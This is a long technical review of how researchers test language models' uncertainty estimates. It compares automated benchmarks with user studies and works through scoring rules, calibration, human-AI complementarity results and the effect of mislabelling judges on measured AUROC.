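# Automated Benchmarks and User Studies as Tests of Language Models' Uncertainty Estimates

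## Uncertainty estimates and the two ways of testing them

A large language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones, so someone who asks for a drug dosage or a date can tell little from the wording about whether to believe the reply. Researchers have therefore developed uncertainty methods, which give each answer a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. They usually build these methods to let people know when to trust the model.

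Researchers can test an uncertainty method with an automated benchmark or a user study. In a benchmark, software runs the method on a fixed set of questions and checks its numerical estimates against whether the model's answers are correct, without anyone using the estimates. In a user study, people see the model's answers, with or without the estimates, and researchers measure what those people then believe, decide or achieve. Benchmarks are cheap and far more common than user studies. Researchers disagree about how well benchmark scores predict benefits to users.

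### Where the numbers come from

The most direct source of confidence is the set of probabilities that a model computes as it writes. It writes in tokens (words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, but this product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, and a hundred give 0.006. To correct for length, many methods average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that this correction has worked in some experiments but has little theory behind it. These methods also require access to the token probabilities, which the company that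 runs a model may not release.

A second family of methods samples several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measures how well they agree. But the same answer can be worded in many ways. If ten replies to a question about the capital of France are "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" three times, a count of wordings gives three answers instead of one. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, uses another language model to group the replies by meaning: two replies go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. In the simpler version, p is the share of replies in a group, and the semantic entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the groups. This is 0 for the ten Paris replies, whereas the same formula applied to the three wordings gives 1.09. If a model names the right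 target of a cancer drug in five replies and a wrong one in the other five, the semantic entropy is 0.69. The method is known to miss consistent errors, since a model that has absorbed a common misconception will repeat it in all ten replies and the entropy will be zero. It also multiplies the computation needed for each answer.

Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, prompted models for a guess and the probability that it was right. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, the stated probability differed from the actual success rate by 0.024 on average, compared with 0.078 for a confidence based on how often the same answer came up in ten samples. Later results are less encouraging. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token probabilities for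 the same answers, and 60 to 78 points higher than the models' accuracy. At least one of those models, Gemma-3-4B, is small, but large models can be overconfident too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six laboratories, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of about 98 out of 100 and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 ranged from nearly calibrated to mildly overconfident. In the test with buried evidence, the six laboratories' models gave 120 of their 167 wrong answers with a confidence above 80.

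Trained predictors take more preparation. A researcher collects questions with known answers, marks the language model's replies right or wrong, and fits a small statistical model that predicts the mark from the hidden states, the internal numbers the language model computes to produce each token. Farquhar and colleagues built one for comparison, and it performed worse on questions from a different collection than the training questions. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) proposes a variant that predicts semantic entropy from the hidden states, which saves the computation needed for repeated sampling.

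Some of these numbers describe one particular answer, and others describe the spread of a model's possible answers to a question. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reserves "confidence" for the first and "uncertainty" for the second. A model can have a wide spread and still give high confidence to one answer. Much of the literature uses the words interchangeably, and for most purposes a benchmark only needs a number that goes up or down with the chance of error.

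### From question to score

To benchmark semantic entropy, for example, Farquhar and colleagues took 400 test questions from each of five existing collections, including TriviaQA (trivia) and BioASQ (life sciences). They withheld the background passages that come with some questions because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. Each model then answered each question once with the randomness nearly off and ten more times with it on. Only the first answer was marked, and the method computed its uncertainty estimate from the other ten.

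Next, a correctness judge decides whether the answer is right. The judge can be a person, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, or another language model. Here it was GPT-4, which received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer and had to say yes or no to whether the two answers meant the same thing. The judge's mistakes affect the score, so the choice of judge can change the ranking of methods.

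In the last step, software compares the estimates with the right-or-wrong labels. Semantic entropy scored an average of 0.790 on a measure called AUROC across 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.687 for the trained predictor. The models tested (Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral) are long out of date, so these scores are now of historical interest. The procedure is still in use, and Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods with a similar one in *The Origins of Stochasticity*.

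### What the scores measure

Five example answers can show how the main scores work. Three are correct, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.3.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in all but one pair, where it has 0.6 and the wrong answer has 0.7, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC is 1 when every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 on average when confidence is assigned at random.

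The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. For the five answers, the score is (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.7² + 0.3²) / 5 = 0.158, and more than half of the total comes from the wrong answer given with 0.7 confidence. On four-choice questions, a guesser who always reports 25% confidence gets 0.1875 on average. That score should be easy to beat, but ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ConfidenceBench* that five of the 15 models they tested did worse.

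Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. The scorer groups answers of similar confidence into bins, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If the five answers go into two bins, divided at 0.5, the upper bin has an average confidence of 0.75 and three right out of four, a gap of zero. The lower bin holds one wrong answer at 0.3, a gap of 0.3. The ECE is 4/5 × 0 + 1/5 × 0.3 = 0.06. With ten bins of equal width, however, each answer has its own bin and the ECE rises to 0.34. Larger question sets reduce this effect, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues, who used ten bins for 200 questions, caution that the result still depends on the choice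 of bins.

Selective prediction means accepting the answers whose confidence is above some threshold and rejecting or checking the rest. A threshold of 0.5 accepts four of the five answers. Three of those four are right, so accuracy is 75%, compared with 60% for all five. Raising the threshold to 0.75 accepts only two answers, both right, and somebody has to handle the other three in another way.

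Halving every confidence keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC stays at 5/6, but the Brier score worsens to about 0.26. Replacing all five confidences with 0.6, the overall share of correct answers, removes all information about which answer to doubt.

| Confidence | AUROC | Brier score | ECE (two bins) | Accepted above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.158 | 0.06 | 4 answers, 3 right |
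| Halved | 0.83 | 0.260 | 0.27 | none |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0 | 5 answers, 3 right |

The constant 0.6 has a perfect ECE but is useless for choosing between answers. Tian and colleagues make the same point with a system that guesses at random on questions with two options and reports 50% each time. The halved numbers sort the answers well but get a worse Brier score than the constant. So the measures test different properties. A company that sends the least confident fifth of its answers to a human checker needs only the order to be right, whereas a patient who reads "45%" beside an answer needs about 45% of such answers to be correct. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between scores that help to separate right from wrong answers and scores that represent true probabilities.

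Such conflicts occur in real comparisons. Ou and colleagues tested 16 methods on trivia questions with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Ecc, a method based on agreement among samples, had the best ECE (0.41) and the best Brier score (0.33). It also had the worst AUROC (0.37), which means that, given one right and one wrong answer, it usually assigned higher confidence to the wrong one. A plausible explanation is that the model got most of the questions wrong, so a method with generally low confidence scored best on ECE and Brier score even though it ranked the answers badly.

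A developer can often improve calibration by fitting a rescaling formula to some answers with known labels, so a comparison of methods may depend on whether it is made before or after rescaling. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), trained predictors had the best ECE and Brier score on the raw numbers, but after rescaling, the methods that use only the model's output generally had the lower ECE. A method can also get a high AUROC just by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) checked for this early in a model's reasoning. Once the comparison included question difficulty, hidden states added little across questions, although they still helped to separate two answers to the same question.

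### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the world

The Brier score is popular because its expected penalty is lowest when a method reports the true chance that an answer is right. If that chance is q and the method reports p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q. The second term remains however well the method works, and is 0.25 for an answer with an even chance of being right.

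A better model would remove some of that remaining doubt, but not all of it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limits. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) give the example of GPT-4o mini answering 6 when asked for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. The correct digit is 5, and more training could fix the mistake. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world. No amount of training data can make tomorrow's temperature certain. Liu and colleagues give the example of "What is the capital of this country?", which has no single answer until the user names the country.

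The difference matters because the user should respond differently to each kind of uncertainty. If the model is unsure of a digit, the user can check it with a calculator. If the question is unclear, the user can reword it, and if the weather is uncertain, the user can make a plan that works either way. The user cannot tell from a single confidence number which of these to do. Semantic entropy, for instance, rises both when a model lacks the knowledge and when the question allows several good answers, and Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate the two.

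### How a user study works

A user study starts with a task in which people have to make a decision. Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, ask whether people who receive advice with an uncertainty estimate do better than people who receive the same advice without one, and better than people who receive no advice. Suppose researchers randomly assign 300 nurses to these three arms, 100 to each, and every nurse answers the same 20 questions about drug interactions. Nurses without AI get 12 right on average, nurses who see the model's answers get 14, and nurses who see the answers with a confidence figure get 15. The uplift from the estimate is one question in 20. Without the answers-only arm, the researchers would see a gain of three questions and could not tell how much of it came from the answers alone.

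The obvious outcome to record is decision accuracy, the number of right decisions, but studies can also record reliance, which means acting on the model's answer. Reliance is appropriate when people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The five answers above show that it can change while a benchmark score stays the same. A user who accepts every answer rated above 0.5 accepts the three right answers and the wrong one at 0.7, and rejects the wrong one at 0.3, so four of the five decisions are appropriate. If the same user sees the halved numbers, he rejects all five answers and only two of the decisions are appropriate, although AUROC is unchanged.

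Trust is the belief that one can depend on the system. Researchers measure it with questionnaires or infer it from behaviour, such as how much a participant will bet on the next answer. Trust can differ from reliance, because a user in a hurry may accept answers from a system they distrust. An uncertainty estimate can also help people by halving the time they spend checking answers, even if accuracy stays the same. A study that records only accuracy would not detect this benefit.

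In a user study, unlike a benchmark, researchers must choose how to display the estimate. An estimate of 0.6 can appear as a percentage, as the word "probably" or as shading behind a doubtful sentence, and people may react differently to each. The results can therefore depend on both the estimate and its display.

### What is in dispute

Psychologists and test designers use "ecological validity" for the degree to which a test's conditions resemble those in which people really use the system, and "predictive validity" for the degree to which its score predicts the outcome it stands for, in this case how well users decide. A benchmark could have either without the other. Questions copied from real users would give it realistic material, but its score might still not show whether a confidence figure changes anyone's decision. A benchmark of trivia questions would be unrealistic for nurses, but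 it could still rank methods in order of how much they improve nurses' decisions.

Devic and colleagues argue that nobody has shown that better calibration scores lead to better decisions, and that researchers who compete on those scores may improve them without helping users. The case for benchmarks is that simple measures lay the groundwork for harder ones, and that studies with people are too expensive and slow to guide the everyday work of building methods. Benchmarks do cost less. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods using a single graphics card and paid access to one commercial model. Devic and colleagues reply that this saves nothing if a method that passes a benchmark later makes decisions worse or loses the system its users' trust. Researchers could test much of what is in dispute by giving several methods with different benchmark scores to separate groups of users and checking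 whether the methods with better scores improve users' decisions more.

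## Mathematical results on when a better score means a better decision

The case for automated scores is strongest when the user knows nothing about the subject and can only accept an answer or check it. Suppose that checking costs 1 dollar and always reveals the truth, while accepting a wrong answer costs 5 dollars. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it costs 5(1 − p) dollars on average, which is more than 1 dollar whenever p is below 0.8. The user should therefore check every answer with a confidence below 0.8 and accept the rest. For other costs, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the checking cost to the error cost.

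In the five-answer example, the three right answers had confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the two wrong ones had 0.7 and 0.3. This user accepts the answers at 0.9 and 0.8 and checks the other three, for a total loss of 3. Accepting everything would give a loss of 10 from the two wrong answers. When the confidences are halved, they all fall below 0.8, so the user checks all five answers and the loss rises to 5, although AUROC is unchanged. If the user knew about the halving, he could lower his threshold to 0.4 and bring the loss back to 3, because the halved confidences contain the same information. He can take confidences at face value only if they are calibrated.

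*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) restates the general result from earlier work. If a decision depends only on a calibrated confidence, no policy based on that confidence does better than a fixed threshold. This holds whenever accepting a right answer is better than checking it and checking a wrong answer is better than accepting it.

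### Scores that suit this user

A proper scoring rule is a score, such as the Brier score, that is best on average when a method reports the true probability. The Brier score is also directly linked to a user's decision to accept an answer or check it. If accepting an error carries a loss of 1 and checking carries a loss of c, between 0 and 1, the user checks when the confidence p is below 1 − c.

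- If the answer is right, a fully informed user would pay nothing. This user wastes c whenever c is below 1 − p. Averaged over all values of c, the waste is (1 − p)²/2.
- If the answer is wrong, a fully informed user would check it and pay c. This user accepts it whenever c is above 1 − p and pays 1 instead. The extra cost averages p²/2.

Both are half the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. The Brier score is therefore twice the avoidable cost per answer, averaged over a group of users in which every value of c is equally common. The Brier score for the five answers is 0.158, so these users lose an average of 0.079 times the cost of an error per answer.

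A particular user can still do better with confidences that have a worse Brier score. Suppose checking an answer costs 3 and accepting an error costs 5, so the threshold for accepting an answer is a confidence of 0.4. With the halved confidences, the user checks three answers and accepts no errors, for a total cost of 9. With a confidence of 0.6 for every answer, the user accepts all five, including two errors, for a total cost of 10, even though the Brier score is better (0.24 compared with 0.26).

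Blackwell informativeness is a stricter criterion that covers all users at once. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) explains that one set of calibrated probabilities is at least as good as another for every decision-maker if it is a mean-preserving spread of the other, meaning that it has the same average but is more spread out. Suppose one calibrated method gives 0.9 to half of the answers and 0.3 to the rest, while another gives 0.6 to all of them. At the original costs of 1 for checking an answer and 5 for accepting a wrong one, a user of the second method checks every answer, at a cost of 1 each. A user of the first method accepts the answers rated 0.9, at an expected cost of 0.5 each, and checks the rest, for an average cost of 0.75.

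This spread does not improve ECE, as the constant 0.6 showed. A developer can get nearly the same result on new questions by giving every answer the model's past accuracy as its confidence. If the model answered 720 of 1,000 labelled questions correctly, a constant 0.72 will usually have an ECE of about two percentage points or less on another 1,000 questions of the same kind. The user with a threshold of 0.8 would check every answer and gain nothing from the figure. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found, as Ou and colleagues did, that well-calibrated confidence does not necessarily rank correct answers above wrong ones.

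A proper score is therefore a good guide for someone who accepts or checks answers with no other information, but ECE alone is a poor one.

### When the user knows something too

Most people who consult a model can judge some of its answers themselves. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, studied when a person and an algorithm achieve complementarity, meaning that together they make smaller errors on average than either would alone.

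They divide cases into kinds and give the human and the algorithm an average error for each kind. They make two assumptions about a person who uses the algorithm. The combined error depends only on the two separate errors, and it lies somewhere between them. It is then a weighted average for each kind of case, with a weight w on the human. If the algorithm is at least as accurate overall, complementarity occurs exactly when

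(H − A) × average of w < covariance of w and (a − h),

where H and A are the overall errors of the human and the algorithm, and h and a are their errors on a given kind of case. The covariance is large when people rely on themselves most in the cases where the algorithm does worst compared with them.

Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with doctors who grade the severity of a disease in two equally common types of patient. On average, the doctors alone are off by 0.75 grades and the algorithm is off by 0.5.

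| Reliance | Doctors' error, by patient type | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctors | Combined average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the weaker party | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Mostly on the stronger party | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Same, with more varied errors | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the last row, the left side of the condition is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the covariance is 0.175, so the combination beats both parties. In the middle row, the covariance is only 0.1. Complementarity is impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, or if the weight is the same for every kind. Even when complementarity is achieved, there is always at least one kind of case on which the combination does no better than the human alone. In the last row, for example, the doctors' error for the second type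 of patient rises from 0.35 to 0.46.

Devic and colleagues cite this result as a condition for uplift, but complementarity is a stricter standard than uplift. In the middle row, the algorithm cuts the doctors' average error from 0.75 to 0.53, a large improvement for their patients. This case fails the condition only because the algorithm alone would have a slightly lower average error.

The model also contains no confidence figures, so they could matter only by changing the weights, for instance by showing doctors which patients the algorithm does badly on. A constant confidence of 0.72 cannot do this, however well calibrated it is, and an informative figure may not either if the doctors already recognise those patients.

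### Confidence that fits the user's own judgement

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez include the AI's confidence in the model. Their decision-maker has some confidence of her own before she sees it. They assume she is rational in the limited sense that, if she would accept an answer at given levels of both confidences, she would also accept it if either were higher. They call such a policy monotone.

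In an invented example of how this can go wrong, a nurse reads 400 chatbot answers about patients, 100 in each of the four cells below. The loss is again 1 for a check and 5 for an accepted error.

| Chatbot's confidence | Right when the nurse is doubtful | Right when the nurse is confident | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 65% | 75% | 70% |

The chatbot is perfectly calibrated, and the nurse's own confidence is a good sign that an answer is right. When the chatbot reports 0.5, the answer depends on something in the patient's chart that the nurse has read and the chatbot has not. The best policy is to accept only the answers in the 90% cell, for a total loss of 350, with 50 from the ten errors and 300 from the checks. But this policy requires the nurse to accept answers at 0.5 and check answers at 0.7 when she is equally confident about both. The best monotone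 policy is to accept whenever she is confident, for a loss of 375. She could follow that policy without looking at the chatbot's figure, so the figure gives her no uplift.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many decision problems in which every monotone policy is worse than the best policy, although the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the human's confidence is sensible. This can happen even when the AI reports the exact probability given everything it has seen. Devic and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as a proof that calibrated models will always be suboptimal. The theorem shows that such problems exist but doesn't show how common they are.

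The same work proposes a remedy called human alignment, which requires that the chance of being right never falls when the human's confidence and the AI's confidence both rise or stay the same. If this holds exactly, some monotone policy is optimal. If it holds approximately, the loss is at most proportional to the size of the violation. One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI's figure separately for each level of the user's confidence. The nurse would then see 90% or 75% when she is confident and 65% or 10% when she is doubtful. With a threshold of 80%, she would accept only the cases displayed as 90%, for a loss of 350. But the software would need to know how confident she was before it displayed its figure.

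Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for this pattern in 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people on four tasks. People's confidence rose steadily with the AI's, in line with the monotone assumption. They outperformed the AI alone on only one task, naming the city in a photograph, which was also the task with the best alignment. The tasks also differ in many other ways, and the researchers ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution until someone varies alignment within one task.

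They did so themselves in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and gave their confidence. They then saw an AI's probability of red and could change their guess. The AI's probabilities were calibrated by design in three groups of about 100 people. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. In the least aligned group, the visible cards tilted towards the AI's probability and so hid what the AI had missed.

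Participants whose first guess was not the best one were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess in the two better-aligned groups than in the least aligned group. Yet ECE was lowest, and therefore best, in the least aligned group, at 0.036 compared with 0.055 and 0.090 in the other two.

These 15 points are weaker evidence about confidence displays than they seem, because the groups saw different cards. The researchers also calculated that the best accuracy a monotone player could reach was nearly the same in all groups, so the theorem does not explain most of the gap. They suggest that people can learn more when the AI disagrees with them more often. A fourth group gives a cleaner test, because it saw cards biased in the same way as the least aligned group's, but with probabilities multicalibrated on data from 302 other participants. The largest violation of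 alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and people's final guess was the best one about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been the best one, but weak otherwise. ECE hardly changed (0.036 to 0.033), so a benchmark that reported it would not have shown the improvement.

### When a distorted confidence helps

The results so far assume that users draw sensible conclusions from what they see. If users give advice too little weight, showing them an inaccurate confidence figure might correct for it. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this idea on four tasks, each with two possible answers: dating a painting, identifying a city, detecting sarcasm and guessing whether someone's income was high.

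Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice as a marker on the same scale, and could then change their response. The "AI" advice was the average response of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. In a first round with 49 to 79 people per task, participants changed their response about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model of this behaviour and used it to find the transformation of the advice that should lead to the best final answers. It kept the recommended answer but made even the least certain advice look fairly confident.

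They then recruited 50 new US participants for each task and randomly gave them either the original or the exaggerated advice. The exaggerated advice improved accuracy more on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with 50 British participants per task, the exaggerated advice raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The effect on accuracy for the two countries combined was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

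In this experiment, though, the advice was more accurate than the participants on every task. On paintings it was right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for participants on their own, so almost anything that made them defer more would have helped. The gain does not show that they got better at telling good advice from bad. The two tasks with the most accurate advice also had the largest gains, as expected if people simply deferred more. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, give feedback on individual questions, or study how people adapt over time. Users might eventually notice the exaggeration and stop believing the figures. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use.

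When the goal is to improve people's own calibration, the opposite distortion, underconfidence, can be useful. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, then practised while seeing the output of an image classifier with 94% accuracy, and finally worked without it. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, another saw a calibrated version, and the third saw only its verdicts. The first group's own calibration error, measured as a mean squared gap, fell from 0.063 to about 0.04, while the other two groups' errors hardly changed. Accuracy rose slightly and about equally in all three groups. Novices who were right about 70% of the time had been far too sure of themselves, and from the cautious probabilities they learned a more suitable general level of confidence,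 but not which cells were hard.

Exaggerating the AI's confidence therefore helped people who were using good advice, while understating it helped people who would later have to work alone. In both cases, a calibration score for the AI would rank the less helpful display higher.

### Confidence figures that contradict each other

A user may also compare or combine several confidence figures, which then need to be consistent with one another. If a model is 60% sure that a person was born in 1953, it should be at least 60% sure that the person was born in the 1950s. If only one of two drugs can be the right answer, their probabilities should not add up to more than 100%.

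*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) introduces CoherenceBench, a benchmark that tests for such consistency and other properties. Models gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time. Common methods for reducing calibration error did not change these contradictions. Step-by-step reasoning and training on human feedback improved the models' usefulness scores but did not make their confidence figures coherent.

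Matta and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates must be coherent to be useful, since a number that breaks the rules of probability cannot support decisions such as when to withhold an answer. This claim is too strong for a user who decides whether to accept or check each answer separately. That user needs 80% of the answers marked 0.8 to be right, and is not harmed if the numbers for two related questions conflict. The argument is stronger when a user weighs several possible diagnoses, or when the mix of questions changes. For example, a model may be underconfident on easy versions of questions and overconfident on hard ones. These errors can cancel out in a benchmark with equal numbers of each but reappear for a user who asks mostly one kind.

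Another line of work replaces the single figure with a set of possible answers. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), an expert first proposes a set, such as two possible diagnoses, and the AI then removes some candidates and adds others. The AI must rarely remove a true answer that the expert included, and must often add one that the expert missed. Within these limits, the final set should be as small as possible. The paper proves that the best solution needs one score for each candidate and two thresholds, one that the expert's candidates must pass to stay in the set and another that new candidates must pass to join it.

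The resulting sets balanced size and coverage better than sets from the human or the AI alone, in tests that included images and text-based medical decisions. Unlike an ordinary confidence score, the design takes the expert's knowledge into account from the start. But it measures success by whether a small set contains the correct answer, and a doctor must still choose one diagnosis from the set and could choose wrongly.

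### Which assumptions hold for people reading chatbot answers

The accept-or-check model fits software better than it fits most readers. A company that automatically sends uncertain answers to a human checker decides using only the confidence, and it can estimate what checks and errors cost. Devic and colleagues accept that ECE and Brier scores may already be useful for this kind of selective prediction. The model also nearly fits a person who asks about a completely unfamiliar subject. But someone who asks about her own illness, job or code usually knows things that the chatbot does not, as the nurse did.

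Checking is also less reliable than the model assumes. If a check finds only half of the errors, it saves 2.5(1 − p) on average instead of 5(1 − p), and the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.6. A specialist and a layperson may therefore need different thresholds even if their mistakes are equally harmful. A long answer can also be right in most sentences and wrong in one, so a single probability that the answer is right may have no clear meaning.

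The assumptions about users with their own knowledge hold only in part. In the card game and the four earlier tasks, people on average trusted an answer more when the displayed confidence was higher, but they had recorded their own view before seeing the AI's. A chatbot user often reads the answer before forming a view, so the model's confidence cannot be aligned with the user's view unless the software collects that view first. Donahue and colleagues also assume that the combined result lies between what the person and the model would achieve alone, but it does not have to. A chatbot's explanation can remind a programmer of a solution that neither had proposed, or lead her to abandon a correct one.

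*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the work on prediction sets to repeated exchanges between a human and an AI, where each contribution from the AI can change what the human does next. This makes it infeasible to calibrate in advance on stored data, because the stored responses come from people who had not seen the AI's earlier contributions. Most benchmarks of uncertainty methods rely on this kind of fixed data.

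## Errors in automated correctness labels

The calculations so far assumed that every answer was correctly labeled right or wrong. On a benchmark, these labels come from the correctness judge, which can make mistakes. In the five-answer example, AUROC was 5/6 with correct labels. If the judge marks the right answer at 0.9 as wrong, two answers are marked right (0.8 and 0.6) and three are marked wrong (0.9, 0.7 and 0.3). The answer marked right now has the higher confidence in only three of the six pairs, so AUROC falls to 1/2, the score of random confidence, even though the answers and confidences haven't changed. The Brier score about doubles, from 0.158 to 0.318.

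A single mistake on a different answer can have the opposite effect.

| Answer that the judge mislabels | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.83 |
| Right answer at 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Right answer at 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Right answer at 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer at 0.7 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer at 0.3 | 0.50 |

The average of the five single mistakes is 0.73, so a judge that errs at random makes the method look somewhat worse than it is. If the judge tends to err on the answers at 0.6 or 0.7, the method looks perfect.

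### Errors unrelated to confidence

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out when labelling errors change the ranking of methods. They start with errors that are independent of the confidence score. Among answers that are really right, the judge is as likely to mislabel a high-confidence answer as a low-confidence one, and the same holds among wrong answers. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong, and A the true AUROC. Suppose we draw one answer marked right and one marked wrong.

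- With probability ab, both labels are true. The answer marked right then has the higher confidence with probability A.
- With probability (1 − a)(1 − b), both labels are false. The two answers have swapped places, so the probability is 1 − A.
- In the remaining cases, both answers are really right or both are really wrong, and the probability is 1/2.

Adding these up and simplifying gives

measured AUROC = 1/2 + (A − 1/2)(a + b − 1).

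The distance of every method's score from 0.5 shrinks by the same fraction. If 90% of the labels in each group are true, methods with true scores of 0.80 and 0.70 get 0.74 and 0.66. The better method stays ahead as long as a and b, the shares of true labels in the two groups, add up to more than 1. Santilli and colleagues describe the score in this case as noisy but unbiased. That is correct for the order of the methods, but the values are biased towards 0.5. On a small question set, noise can also reverse the order of two methods with similar scores.

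Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a similar formula for a judge that flips each label with probability p. The measured score is A(1 − 2p) + p, where A is the true score. The two formulas agree when right and wrong answers are equally common, but Santilli and colleagues' version implies a larger loss when most answers are right. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the judge mislabels a tenth of the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones, the judge marks 180 answers as wrong, and 90 of those are right. Two uncertainty methods with true scores of 0.80 and 0.70 then get measured scores of 0.65 and 0.60, which halves the difference between them. A judge with a fixed error rate therefore becomes less useful as the models it marks become more accurate.

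### Answer length as a shared cause

The ranking of methods becomes unreliable when the judge's errors depend on the confidence score. If the judge tends to mark confident answers as right even when they are wrong, and doubtful ones as wrong even when they are right, a method's measured AUROC is too high. The opposite pattern of errors makes it too low. The size of this distortion differs between methods, so a worse method can rank above a better one, and adding more questions does not correct the error.

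An uncertainty method normally has no access to the judge's labels, and the judge has no access to the confidence scores. Santilli and colleagues therefore conclude that any link between the labels and the scores must come from some property of the question or the answer that affects both. They call this a mutual bias. For example, unusual wording can lower both a model's confidence and the answer's overlap with the reference answer. They study one such property, length, in detail. Santilli and several of the same colleagues had already reported its effect in a 2024 workshop paper, *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics*.

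When a judge measures correctness by word overlap, extra words can lower a correct answer's score. ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference contain in the same order. Its precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, its recall is the length divided by the number of words in the reference, and its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is the single word "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so its F1 score is 0.29. A correct answer of n words that contains a one-word reference scores 2/(n + 1).

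AUROC requires each answer to be labeled right or wrong, so the researcher must choose a threshold. At the common threshold of 0.5, the judge accepts correct answers of up to three words. The limit rises to five words at 0.3 and 19 at 0.1. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that most reference answers in the commonly used question datasets have only one or two words, whereas Santilli and colleagues, following an earlier protocol, told their models to answer in a brief but complete sentence.

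Answer length also affects confidence. If each word is one token with a probability of 0.95, the answer "Paris" has a probability of 0.95 and a six-word sentence giving the same answer has 0.74. ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5 marks the short answer right and the long one wrong, so a method that uses the probability of the whole answer earns credit for giving the long one lower confidence. With correct labels, both answers would be marked right and the pair wouldn't count toward the score. A method that averages over tokens gives both answers 0.95 and gets no such credit, while a method that only counts words and gives shorter answers higher confidence gets full credit.

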